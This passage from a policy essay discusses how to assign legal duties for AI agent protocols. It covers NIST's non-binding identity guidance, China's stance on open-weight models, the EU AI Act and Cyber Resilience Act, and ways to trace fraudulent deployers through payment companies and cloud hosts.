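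The concept paper is not a standard, and no company has to comply with it. NIST is not a regulator, and its guidance generally becomes binding only when a law, a contract or another agency requires it. Non-binding guidance can still influence companies, which would have a strong reason to adopt a NIST identity standard if the government bought only agents that met it. NIST's work matters most for problems that a protocol's maintainers have not solved, such as several agents sharing one account.

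### China's position

Chinese labs publish most of the leading open-weight models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Two Loops* (2026) that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI. Wide use of the models leads to improvements, which attract more users. The House report also cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

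The Chinese government has not promised to keep models open, however. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, examines a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for openness and then for "security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it presumably considered the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster thinks a threat to China's own cybersecurity would more plausibly prompt a change than fear of dissidents using the models, because the state already monitors its domestic internet closely.

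The House report mentions two signs of change. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A developer using such a licence could lose the EU's open-source exemption, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence with limits on large users as free and open-source.

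### Why deployers carry most of the duties

The volunteer in the recruitment example cannot know whether people will use the protocol to hire receptionists, book hotels or run a fraud, but the hotel knows what it is using the agent for and can read the logs, correct a decision and switch the agent off. A rule for deployers can be strict about recruitment and leave hotel bookings alone, whereas a rule for the protocol would have to treat both uses the same.

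Another reason to place the duty on companies that profit from the software is financial. The duty gives them an incentive to check the software or pay someone else to. If the law had instead made OpenSSL's part-time volunteers liable for Heartbleed, they might well have stopped publishing.

The argument is weaker when the publisher is rich and the fault is in a default setting, as in OX Security's dispute with Anthropic over MCP's SDKs. Article 25(4) seems too generous to a publisher backed by Anthropic and Google, because it treats that publisher the same as a volunteer.

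Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, draws finer distinctions. From December 2027, organisations that provide sustained support for open source software intended for commercial use will have to maintain a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators. The Linux Foundation would probably be one of them. These organisations will not face fines, and individual volunteers will not have these duties. Such duties could get a foundation to handle flaws properly without making it answerable for every user, but they would not force the maintainers to accept a proposal like OX Security's.

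### When the deployer is anonymous or abroad

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, and to some whose systems produce output used there. The law firm Cooley describes the Act's reach as global. A non-EU company that sells high-risk systems in the EU must appoint a representative there, so regulators have someone to contact. This should work fairly well for a Singaporean firm that sells AI recruitment agents to European hotels, because the firm wants to keep its customers.

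The Act does little about the swindler with the fake hotel. Booking rooms is not a high-risk use, so the Act would not require logs or human oversight even if regulators knew the swindler's name. The fraud is already illegal, and the difficulty is finding the person responsible. A duty to keep records would not deter someone prepared to steal deposits.

Governments can instead place duties on businesses that the swindler needs and that have a known address, such as cloud hosts, payment companies and domain registrars. A payment company could hold deposits for a new hotel until guests arrive, without reading any messages between agents. This would also reduce cash flow for honest new hotels, so it would make sense to limit the amount held or the length of the delay.

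Requiring agents to prove their identity has a similar drawback. It would make a fraudulent booking agent easier to trace, provided that someone had checked the identity, but it would also expose a person who asks a clinic's agent about an embarrassing illness. The case for identification is much stronger for an agent that takes deposits than for one that only asks questions.
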